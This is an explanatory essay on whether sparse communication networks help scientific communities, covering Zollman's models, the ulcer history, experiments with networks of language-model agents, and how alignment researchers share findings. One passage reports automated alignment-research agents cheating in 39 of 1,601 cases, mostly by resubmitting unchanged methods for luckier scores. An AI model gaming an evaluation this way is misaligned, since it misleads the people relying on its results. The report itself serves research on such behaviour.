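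An experiment that reported only the average would also miss the difference that Zollman's argument is about, which is how groups fail. In Jonard and colleagues' simulated groups of 48, about 80% of agents were on the better option after 2,000 rounds, both in the sparsest networks and in networks with a density of 0.78. Most agents in the sparse groups were right in nearly every run, while in the dense groups everybody was right in about three-quarters of runs and everybody was wrong in the rest.

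Experimenters could use far fewer groups if they arranged the bad luck themselves. If every group saw the same discouraging first results for B, as in the case of the four medical researchers, many more groups would be at risk of giving up on B, and a difference between networks would be easier to detect. Such a test would also show whether people behave like Zollman's agents, which they may not. In experiments on information cascades, according to Zollman's survey, people bought private evidence more often than it was worth. People who value their own evidence that highly might keep testing B after a Zollman agent would have stopped, and a fully connected group would then be less likely to give up on B than the model predicts.

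### Do findings from centralised fields hold up?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared existing scientific communities in *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results*. They collected about 51,000 published claims that a particular drug affects a particular gene, for example by lowering the gene's activity, and checked them against data from a programme that had measured the effects of many drugs on many genes in a standard way.

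For 2,493 of the claims, the literature contained at least two findings, so they could also examine the communities that had produced those findings. Some communities were centralised, with similar methods and the same authors on many of the articles, while others had more independent teams and more varied methods. Claims from the centralised communities replicated less often.

Their finding supports a general worry about communities whose members depend on one another, but it's only indirect evidence for the Zollman effect. They measured whether published claims were right, and a field can publish false claims about a drug without having dropped a better rival theory. The likely cause is that teams with the same people and methods repeat the same errors, which can happen however many colleagues read the papers. Centralisation is also different from density, the property that predicted failure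 in Zollman's simulations. Nobody assigned researchers to communities at random, so centralised groups may have worked on harder questions.

### The bacterium in the stomach

Zollman's own historical evidence is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. He used this example in 2010 to show how agreeing too early can harm a community. The table lists the main events in his account.

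| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1875 | Two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, argue that a bacterium causes ulcers. At about the same time, others first suggest excess acid. |
| 1881–1896 | Several researchers see bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals. |
| 1915 | Doctors successfully use antacids to relieve the symptoms. |
| 1954 | The gastroenterologist Palmer examines stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, finds no bacteria living there, and puts earlier sightings down to contamination. |
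| 1958 | John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, starts treating ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with great success. He cannot get his results published, and the authorities eventually fine him. |
| 1978 | Researchers at a meeting of American gastroenterologists widely report that reducing acid controls ulcers without curing them. |
| 1979 | Robin Warren sees the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in a human stomach. |
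| 1984 | Warren and Barry Marshall publish the finding. Most colleagues reject it at first. |
| 2005 | Warren and Marshall receive the Nobel Prize. |

Palmer missed the bacterium because he stained his tissue samples, as biologists do to make bacteria visible under a microscope, with the common Gram stain, which shows *H. pylori* poorly. A silver stain shows it well, but in the 1950s people mostly used silver for nerve tissue, and nobody had an obvious reason to try it on a stomach. Warren did use it, though Zollman could not establish why.

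In Zollman's account, researchers took both the acid and bacterial theories of ulcers seriously until 1954, when Palmer's study led almost all of them to abandon the bacterial one. This was sensible, because Palmer's study was large and careful and found no bacteria, while the studies that reported bacteria were smaller and less thorough. If acid had been the whole cause, people would now praise the researchers for not wasting effort. Zollman suggests that Palmer's study was too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or found it convincing. He admits that this is probably idle speculation if it is only about ulcers, but he uses it to ask which kinds of community are less prone to such errors.

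### Had researchers already given up on bacteria?

Zollman's reading depends on researchers having abandoned the bacterial hypothesis after Palmer's article, not before it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease and Its Relevance for Network Epistemology*. They used digital text analysis on the literature about the causes of ulcers from the ten years before the article. Their results suggest that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis by the time Palmer published.

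If they are right, Palmer's study can't have caused the abandonment, so the ulcer case isn't an example of one misleading result reaching everyone and stopping the research. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't illustrate harm from too much communication, and that other examples may be hard to find in the history of science.

Their evidence concerns what researchers published, which is a reasonable guide to what the field was working on but does not show what every doctor tried on patients. It also does not explain why the bacterial theory faded before 1954. Earlier discouraging evidence might have spread through the field and had the effect Zollman attributed to Palmer's study, but that is a new historical claim, and someone would have to find the evidence and show that it had this effect.

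Palmer's study may still have mattered later. According to Zollman, Warren and Marshall met resistance mainly because their colleagues accepted Palmer's conclusion. If so, the study's widely known but mistaken result did harm by making it harder to revive a theory that researchers had already dropped. This is a smaller role than the one Zollman gave the study, and his simulations, which start with researchers already divided between the two options, were not designed to represent it.

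### How well does the case fit the model?

Even on Zollman's chronology, Palmer's error was of a different kind from those in the model. The simulated researchers go wrong because of chance, and chance errors become rare as samples grow. If half of Palmer's patients had carried the bacterium and his stain had revealed it in only one carrier out of ten, about 50 of his 1,000 patients should have tested positive, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 10²². His method must have missed the bacteria almost every time, so examining 10,000 patients would not have corrected the error.

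Larger batches, which Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to fewer links, would have made the wrong conclusion more convincing. The field needed someone using another method, and a sparse network provides this only if a person who has not heard of the negative result happens to choose a different stain. The drug and gene claims also held up better when they came from communities with more varied methods.

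Lykoudis's case is closer to the model. Like the last optimist in a cycle, he kept using the treatment that most of his profession had rejected, but his results reached almost nobody. If the reports of his success are accurate, his colleagues needed more communication from him, but journals and officials did not take him seriously. His position resembles that of the marginalised group in Wu's model, whose evidence the dominant group ignores.

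The model also assumes that work on A reveals nothing about B. In the ulcer case, years of research on acid showed that patients relapsed when they stopped the treatment. This gave researchers a reason to look for another cause, though it did not prove that bacteria were responsible. Warren's observation came a year after the 1978 reports. Researchers had abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for decades, whereas abandonment in the 2007 model is permanent.

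### Why history is a poor place to look

A single failure would be weak evidence even if it fitted the model perfectly. At Zollman's original settings, the cycle of ten also loses the better option in about 3% of runs, so a historian cannot infer from one community's failure that it was too well connected. She would need failure rates for many fields and some measure of who was reading whom in each.

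Cases are also hard to find because historians can recognize only the mistakes that were later corrected. They know that the bacterial theory was better because somebody eventually went back to it. In the failure that Zollman's 2007 model predicts, nobody ever goes back to the better theory, B, so the community's records look the same as those of a community that was right to reject B. This may partly explain why Radomski and colleagues expect clear examples to be scarce, although examples would also be scarce if the effect hardly ever occurred.

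Evidence collected regardless of what researchers believe could distinguish between the two explanations. Danchev and colleagues had such evidence for drugs and genes, from a programme that tested thousands of combinations whether or not the claims about them were popular. A similar programme could test treatments that doctors dropped after a few poor results. If it found that tightly connected specialities had wrongly dropped more treatments than loosely connected ones, that would be the first field evidence for the Zollman effect itself.

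## What happens when the researchers are AI models or rely on them?

Scientists who consult the same AI system get advice from one source, even if they never read one another's papers. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated a community of 100 scientists to find out when such advice narrows what a field tries (*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, 2026).

Their model treats research as a search on a rugged landscape. Each scientist's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision depends on up to nine of the others. The AI can advise on the ten "computational" decisions, such as which machine-learning method to use when screening drugs, but not on the other ten, such as which animal to test a drug on. Each scientist can experiment only with the decisions in her own speciality. The scientists form a random network in which everyone is linked,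 directly or through others.

In each round, a scientist does one of three things:

1. With a probability of 10% (20% in some runs), she looks at her most successful neighbour and copies that strategy if it beats her own.
2. Otherwise, she may consult the AI, with a probability that Fazelpour and colleagues call the use rate. It returns the computational decisions of the most successful scientist in the whole community, and she adopts them if they improve her results.
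3. If she does neither, she changes one decision in her speciality and keeps the change if it helps.

Consulting the AI takes time away from experimenting. At an AI use rate of 25%, a scientist experiments in about 68% of rounds, but at 87.5%, in only 11%.

The advice helped when the computational decisions could be made separately from the others. In an invented example, the scores of four strategies are:

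| | Tests on mice | Tests on rats |
|---|---|---|
| Screening method X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Screening method Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The leading team uses X and mice, so the AI recommends X to everybody. A team that uses Y and rats would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 if it switched to X, so it rejects the advice and wastes a round. If X were better than Y with both animals, the advice would have helped.

Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of a community without AI. When at least 80% of the dependencies lay within either the computational group or the other group, moderate use of the AI improved the final strategies. At 70% or below, moderate use made little difference, and heavy use did harm.

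The AI reduced the variety of strategies at every setting, by 25% on average. This did no harm when the community was converging on good computational decisions, but the benefit shrank as scientists used the AI more, because they copied the current leader before anyone had found something better. Communities whose members had broad specialities often gained early but ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI. Communities with narrow specialities kept a small gain because they had more gaps for the AI to fill.

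Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. An AI that drew its advice at random from the top tenth of scientists helped only when the two groups of decisions were largely separate. A personalised AI that told each scientist which single computational decision to change helped on a much wider range of problems and preserved variety at low use rates. However, this AI has access to every scientist's full strategy and the exact effect of any change. *DivAlign*, described in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), applies a related idea to real researchers by suggesting directions that suit each person while reducing overlap across the community.

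### Is a shared AI like a colleague whom everyone sees?

Everyone can learn from the AI in this simulation, as they can from Bala and Goyal's royal family. But the AI does no research of its own. It works more like an extra link from every scientist to whoever is currently ahead, used for half of the decisions.

The scientists know exactly how good any strategy is, whereas chance affects the results in Bala and Goyal's model and in Zollman's. Bad advice therefore wastes a round but never misleads them.

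In Zollman's model, the effect of a shared AI would depend on what it passed on. If it accurately reported every result to researchers connected in a cycle, they would in effect form a complete graph and lose the cycle's advantage. If it reported results from only a few famous laboratories, those laboratories would form a royal family. If it gave conclusions without evidence, its users might count one judgement several times, as Angere and Olsson's researchers do. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues covers none of these cases.

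### Agents that only discuss a question

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make it cheap to run experiments on networks of artificial researchers, or *agents*. As with human groups, such an experiment can test the Zollman effect only if the agents must act to get evidence. If the agents only discuss, the experiment can show persuasion or conformity.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, studied discussion in networks of 48 agents. The agents judged whether a medical claim, such as that doctors use the drug terbutaline to treat asthma, was correct, incorrect or neither. An agent's "belief" was the probability its underlying model gave to each answer. Over ten rounds, each agent received a summary of how many neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and then answered again. The agents could not look anything up or run trials.

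The 2,560 runs covered 20 claims, 32 networks and four kinds of community. In the first kind, every agent was a copy of the same model with the same instructions, so all 48 agents started with the same belief. In the second, the copies received random professional labels, such as "mathematician". These agents changed their answers more, but often changed them back, and 65% of these communities still started in complete agreement.

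The other two kinds included versions of the model with extra training in fields such as medicine and chemistry. At the start, about 70% of agents in these communities held the most common belief. In the communities with random labels, this share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points during the discussion, partly because it had more room to rise.

Savcisens and colleagues compared networks with random links and networks in which most links were local. The type of network changed the size of some effects but not their direction. They measured how much the agents agreed with and influenced one another, so the results don't show whether either type of network is better at finding the truth.

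### Agents that must act to learn

In a game described in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents must choose each round between a safe option that pays 10 and an unknown one that costs 8 to try and pays 24. Because the unknown option always pays the same, anyone who observes one trial learns its value. The game can therefore show whether agents leave exploration to others, but it can't produce the Zollman effect, which requires results that can mislead by chance.

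*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's human experiment using groups of 16 copies of OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b. Over 15 rounds, the agents searched a map for its highest point, learning the height of a location only when they or a neighbour chose it. The study used Mason and Watts's eight networks, which have the same number of links but differ in the number of steps between agents.

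In 7,677 of the 7,680 first moves, agents chose the centre of the map. With all 16 agents starting in the same place, the network made no detectable difference. He and colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to begin at a random point, which raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Networks with shorter paths now did better, though the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points. There was no evidence that longer paths helped on more rugged maps.

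The agents chose a location close to a neighbour's previous choice 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the people in the original experiment. Some of these choices may not be copying, because the measure also counts an agent that stays on a peak its neighbours have reached. The heights were exact, so as in the simulation of AI advice, no agent could abandon a good location because of an unlucky result.

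*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) is the closest test so far. It used a true bandit problem with randomly varying payoffs. Groups of ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at one colleague's latest choice and payoff before choosing. Looking and choosing both used up a limited allowance of *tokens*, the units of text that a language model processes.

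Jha and colleagues compared these groups with groups whose members could not observe one another. A simple rule-based program earned significantly more when it could observe the other members, so their choices contained useful information. The three language models tested gained little or lost from observing, with total payoffs changing by +1.5%, +4.0% and −20.7%.

GPT-OSS-20B lost the most. In 93% of comparable cases, the option its agents copied was better than any they had found themselves. Copying was sensible for each agent, but it led the group to try far fewer options than agents working alone, much as in Zollman's model.

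Jha and colleagues then made agents explore by blocking observation 15% of the time and requiring them to try a new option instead. Groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents tried more options as a result, but they still didn't reliably beat agents working alone under the same rule, so too little exploration doesn't fully explain the groups' performance. Another model, Qwen3-14B, often ran out of tokens before choosing an option.

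The experiment does not measure the Zollman effect, because it compares agents that could observe any colleague with agents that could observe none. It also had only eight runs per condition for each model, far fewer than a comparison of Zollman's networks would need.

In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised instructions for doing a task. With GPT-OSS-120B agents, a group's final instructions descended from an average of one first revision when the agents could copy one another and 4.83 when they worked alone. The second figure is high almost by definition, because agents working alone build on their own revisions. Copying did not clearly change accuracy for the same number of tokens.

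The timing of copying mattered for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Agents that spread four observations over the whole run were 2.4 percentage points more accurate at the end than those that made all four in the first ten rounds. Jha and colleagues suggest that waiting gives other agents time to produce something worth copying. This supports short periods of separation, which Wu and O'Connor also accept, more than it supports permanently sparse networks.

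### AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave part of this work to teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one fault in a small language model. One fault was *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false.

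For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it and received a score. It then posted the result and the code to a forum and a leaderboard that the whole team read, so the communication network was close to a complete graph. The team could learn how well a method worked only by trying it. All five agents also started from the same survey of published research.

The teams converged on similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used *preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each fault. On two of the ten faults, however, the agents dropped an early favourite after a different technique scored better.

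Giving each agent a different idea from a human researcher kept a team's methods varied only briefly. Chen and colleagues tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured variety as the equivalent number of equally common families. Teams with five different ideas began at about 3.7, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs every kind of team was at about 1.3.

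It is less clear whether this convergence did harm. Variety did not correlate with performance across the ten faults. But Chen and colleagues also ran a search that accepted only methods an AI judge found surprising. For power seeking, its best method matched the ordinary search's best on the target score and did much better in a separate audit of the model's behaviour, so the ordinary search had apparently missed a better approach. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher but did worse in the audit.

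Chen and colleagues also removed the forum and leaderboard in one sycophancy run, so the agents worked without seeing one another's results. The best method then closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% in the run with the forum. This is the opposite of what the Zollman effect would predict, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these two did. The forum also let agents reuse one another's code, a benefit that Zollman's model leaves out.

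The scores depended partly on luck. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The same luck could give a good method a low score and discourage the whole team from pursuing it.

### How separate are copies of one model?

Copies of an AI model can run separate experiments and get different results by chance. But in Zollman's model, researchers also need different starting opinions, so that some continue with B when others would give up on it.

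Suppose ten identical copies of an AI model in a complete graph start with the same credence that B is better. They see the same results, so their credences stay equal and they make the same choices, as if they were one researcher with batches ten times as large. If their starting credence is drawn at random, then by the earlier argument for a lone learner they fail to settle on B in about two-thirds of runs at Zollman's original settings, compared with 11% for ten researchers with different starting credences. A sparse network could protect the copies only when their starting credence is above 0.5. In the other half of runs, none of them ever tries B, so no network could reduce their failure rate below 50%.

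Real copies can be close to this extreme, as when the agents all started at the centre of the map. Telling them to start at random points separated them, but in Savcisens and colleagues' study, most communities of agents with different professional labels still agreed completely at the start. Extra training in different fields produced more disagreement, so a group of different models is probably closer to a group of separate researchers than copies of one model with different labels are.

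Copies of an AI model do not always choose the same approach. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared the methods of AI agents with those of human teams. OpenAI's Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code used a much wider one. Both agents reached conclusions broadly similar to those of the humans. Such variety helps when a method is at fault, as Palmer's stain was in the ulcer case. Results from Chen and colleagues' jailbreak teams suggest that the variety may not last once agents can see which methods score best.

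## How do results travel among AI alignment researchers?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some test models' behavior or change how models are trained, while others study what happens inside models or work on theory.

AI alignment researchers work at the companies that build the models, at universities, and in non-profit and government institutes. Some findings may reach all of them within hours, while others may never be shared outside the organization that produced them. Applying Zollman's model to these researchers would require knowing who sees whose results. The evidence consists of the rules of the public forums, counts of papers, co-authors and citations, and the impressions of close observers of the field.

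### Two forums with one audience

The main public meeting place for alignment researchers is the Alignment Forum, a website launched in 2018 and run by the team behind LessWrong, a general forum for people who want to improve their reasoning. According to its guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, last revised in 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review. To become a member, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and doing good alignment work for a living was not enough. Anyone else could submit a post and wait up to a few days for a decision, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it.

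The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database. Every new post or comment on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. The Forum's strict rules therefore limit who can publish there, but not who can read it.

Readers vote on posts, and the votes give each author a reputation score called karma, which the two sites count separately. The founders wanted this voting to serve the purpose of peer review without the delay. They also invited researchers to post any thought they would mention to a colleague in the lab. Small findings and failed experiments that a journal might never print can appear within days.

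Membership decisions may shape whose results get attention. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning complained that the moderators refused them membership after "a long and opaque process". This is one person's account from several years ago and doesn't show how often such refusals happened.

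When the guide was written, one person could still have read everything. Several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts in nearly three years, or roughly two a day. The literature has since grown much larger. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on AI and its ethics. Safety papers, which include alignment, rose from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). These counts exclude forum posts and papers that never reached a conference.

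If researchers read every forum post, the public side of the field would be a complete graph, since the posts are open to everyone. No one can now read them all, so the real network depends on what people choose to read. Votes, reputation and recommendations influence that choice, but nobody has measured how much.

### Who works with whom, and whom they cite

It is easier to count which researchers write papers together than which ones read each other's work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defines safety research as work on problems such as deceptive models and loss of control, and ethics research as work on present harms such as discrimination. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members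 of the same community. A chain of five or fewer collaborations linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. This part of their case is weaker, because the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of the 58% therefore reflects a few authors having many coauthors, as in many fields.

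The gap between safety and ethics researchers only partly resembles the earlier example of two laboratories joined by a single link. Those laboratories were choosing between the same two treatments, while safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so their separation does little to preserve rival answers to the same question. It may preserve different methods, though. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and a flaw in a widely used metric would mislead everyone who used it, no matter how few colleagues they heard from.

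Neither study shows how closely safety researchers follow one another. Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers together, which is a much stronger tie than reading. They left out the fastest channels, forum posts and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The network of readers is probably much denser than the network of co-authors.

Citations give some idea of whose work people read. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published up to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all their generative AI research, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22, with each institution credited only for its share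 of a paper's authors.

If many researchers follow the lead of the same three companies, those companies resemble Bala and Goyal's royal family. But a citation doesn't prove influence. People cite company papers because they use the companies' models, and sometimes because they disagree with the papers.

The evidence that alignment researchers think alike comes from observation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of an intellectual monoculture. Ethnographers can notice things that citation counts miss, such as whom people believe, but they cannot tell from this how much more uniform the field is than others.

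### What the companies publish and what they keep

The companies publish a good deal of alignment research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual review of the field, covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. Under the companies' own headings it lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI, 6 for Meta and none for xAI. The lists are selective, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much each company published.

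Google DeepMind has published a general plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Arb Research lists OpenAI's "public alignment agenda" as "None" and notes that the researcher Boaz Barak offers personal views. Outsiders can read OpenAI's papers but have less to go on when guessing which approaches the company has tried and dropped.

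Some company teams also share work in progress. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, published monthly updates. Its counterpart at Google DeepMind copied the idea, using its updates for early findings, repetitions of other people's experiments, and negative results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". A community needs this kind of evidence to judge an approach by more than its successes.

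What the companies hold back is much harder to establish. Strauss and colleagues write that companies increasingly keep research findings internal, but they rely on other people's reporting and did not measure this themselves. Their claims about data are better supported. Only the companies have the logs of how people use their models, their reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can't repeat a study that depends on these, even when the company publishes the conclusions. Arb Research used only public information and warned that its picture is off by an "unknown factor".

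The same alignment researchers can form a dense network for public results and a sparse, disconnected one for internal results. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 20 at each of three companies and 40 elsewhere. Anyone can read a forum post, so the density for public results could be as high as 1. If a company keeps a result to itself, only the finder's 19 colleagues can learn of it. Only 570 of the 4,950 possible links join people at the same company, so the density for internal results is about 0.12. Company researchers also read the forums, so they see both public results and their own company's internal ones, as the secretive group does in Wu's model.

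Companies sometimes exchange findings directly. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot exercise in which each had run its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. The tests covered finished models, not research in progress, so neither company would have learned from them which lines of work the other had abandoned.

### Shared money, teachers and colleagues

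Researchers who never read one another's papers may still depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is listed as a funder of at least 15 of the more than 70 research agendas in Arb Research's review. These agendas range from tests of whether models lie to mathematical theory. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. AI companies fund much of the rest, including nearly all the work on adjusting models after their initial training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work.

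The review names funders but gives no amounts for most agendas, so it shows how widely Coefficient Giving funds the field but not what share of the money it provides. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, reported that three titles in its entry were not those of real papers or posts. The general pattern of funding is therefore more believable than any single entry.

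A common funder can link research groups that a map of co-authors would not show as connected. If its staff read a discouraging result and stop funding an approach, several groups may drop that approach at once, including some that never saw the result or disagreed with it. The funder could also keep an unpopular approach going.

Newcomers often begin with the same reading. The Alignment Forum's guide recommended four introductory series of posts, and one reader reported following this advice "quite seriously/literally" in late 2021. The series covered different schools of thought, but another commenter pointed out that none covered interpretability. Shared reading probably makes newcomers' starting opinions more alike, which is a weakness in Zollman's model. Training programmes such as MATS, which places newcomers with established researchers, probably have a similar effect, though each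 mentor passes on a different view.

People also carry what they know from one employer to another. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works there too. Richard Ngo, who wrote one of the four introductory series, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Such examples are easy to find, but they don't show how often people move or what they pass on. Former employees may have to keep their old employer's results confidential.

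### What happened to sparse autoencoders

One negative result, about sparse autoencoders, travelled through most of these channels. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that researchers train to describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, hoping that each feature will match a concept people recognise. By 2024, many interpretability researchers were working on the method. One of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team was to scale it to larger models, and the team also released Gemma Scope, a set of trained autoencoders, for others to use.

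The first doubts to reach a wide audience came partly from newcomers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to detect some property from a model's internal activity. They found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, and remarked in February 2025 that surprisingly few people had published negative results about sparse autoencoders.

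The two lead researchers described how this might happen in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, posted on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Several times they found a promising result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), looked harder for a strong conventional method to compare it with, and found that the improvement disappeared. They admitted that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A researcher who stopped after the first comparison would have had a positive result to publish.

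In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team reported their own test of ways to detect harmful user requests, even when disguised. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, including some disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes, which use all of the model's activity at a chosen point, were almost perfect. A probe using a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

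The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But the autoencoders had helped the team find formatting quirks in its data that could have misled the probes, and it said it might return to the method if someone made progress on its main faults. Smith and colleagues also wrote that their own experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They changed course because several negative results arrived together and there were few convincing successes.

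Those results were less independent than they look in a list of separate papers. Two of the eight people who signed the Google DeepMind post, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the five-author paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which the post cites as parallel work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that this paper came out of Nanda's group in the MATS programme. The experiments were different, and the overlap doesn't make either result wrong, but a reader who counted the two results as coming from unconnected groups would give the evidence too much weight.

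The post also spread by a route that the bibliometric studies do not cover. Its authors said they did not consider the findings a good fit for a paper, and they published them directly on the forums.

By the end of 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* had listed at least one prominent member of the team, Nanda, under a new label, "pragmatic interpretability", which means using simple tools such as probes on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The team's post had also mentioned other plans, including studying how models change during further training and studying models deliberately made deceptive.

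The Google DeepMind post did not stop the rest of the field from working on sparse autoencoders. Arb Research's review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the family of methods to which sparse autoencoders belong, and only three on pragmatic interpretability. Only one other agenda in the review, attacks on models to expose their weaknesses, has more than 44. The count starts four months before the post and includes projects that were already under way, so it can't show whether the post slowed anyone down.

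Researchers elsewhere also kept testing the method. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues noted in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers had developed several variants of it and applied them to the most advanced models, while negative results on practical tasks kept accumulating. In an artificial test where they knew the true features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

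The Google DeepMind team left open why the autoencoders failed to detect harmful requests. The language model may have no single concept of harmful intent for them to find, in which case the method might be working properly and the test was unsuited to it. Or the concept may have been there and the autoencoder missed it. The artificial test makes the second explanation more plausible, since the features in that test certainly existed. But artificial data may differ from a real language model in ways that matter, so the question isn't settled.

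The case differs from the story of Zollman's four medical researchers, whose mistake began with unlucky trials. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the Google DeepMind result, which came from thousands of test examples and showed a large gap between the methods. If the result is misleading, the likelier reason is the choice of task, much as the choice of stain misled Palmer in the ulcer case. Another difference is that researchers were still using both methods, sparse autoencoders as the popular choice and linear probes as the standard comparison.

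Early positive results with weak comparisons seem to have spread too easily, and the corrections came after many groups had already committed themselves. This is the impression of researchers who took part, and nobody has counted the unpublished failures. Nobody knows how many people changed their plans because of the March post, either. Korznikov and colleagues might have run their test anyway, and some of those who moved on may already have been losing interest.

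## Should alignment researchers share less?

When the Google DeepMind team published its doubts about sparse autoencoders, everyone who read the forums got the discouraging result at about the same time. In Zollman's model, this is dangerous only under certain conditions, and it is unclear how many of them hold in alignment research.

### Does the field meet the model's conditions?

Zollman's doctors can permanently abandon treatment B because they learn about it only when someone uses it. Much alignment research doesn't work this way. A team that proposes a new method for detecting harmful requests normally compares it with an established one, so papers about the new method also add evidence about the old one.

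The condition fits better where an approach needs years of work before anyone can compare it with a rival, as some mathematical theories do. If the few people working on such a theory stop, nobody else will produce evidence about it by accident. Any estimate of how much of the field is like this is a guess. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work in its review but admits it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so the approaches most at risk are the hardest to count.

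The doctors also know exactly how well treatment A works. The nearest equivalent in alignment is adjusting a trained model with human feedback, as companies usually do. They know a good deal about how this works on today's models, but nobody knows how it would work on much more capable ones. This difference matters less than it seems, because sparse networks also did better in Zollman's 2010 version, where researchers are uncertain about both options.

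The effect also requires that single studies often mislead, because the options are close or data is scarce. Some comparisons in alignment are easy, such as Google DeepMind's test of linear probes against sparse autoencoders. Comparisons that depend on rare failures are much harder. Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour will not occur, and that even a 0.1% risk of failure could be catastrophic.

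Suppose that models trained in the standard way do something dangerous once in 10,000 tests, and that a new training method either halves or doubles that rate. A failure is four times as likely if the method doubles the rate as if it halves it, so each failure divides a researcher's odds in the method's favour by four. Restoring those odds takes about 9,200 tests without a failure.

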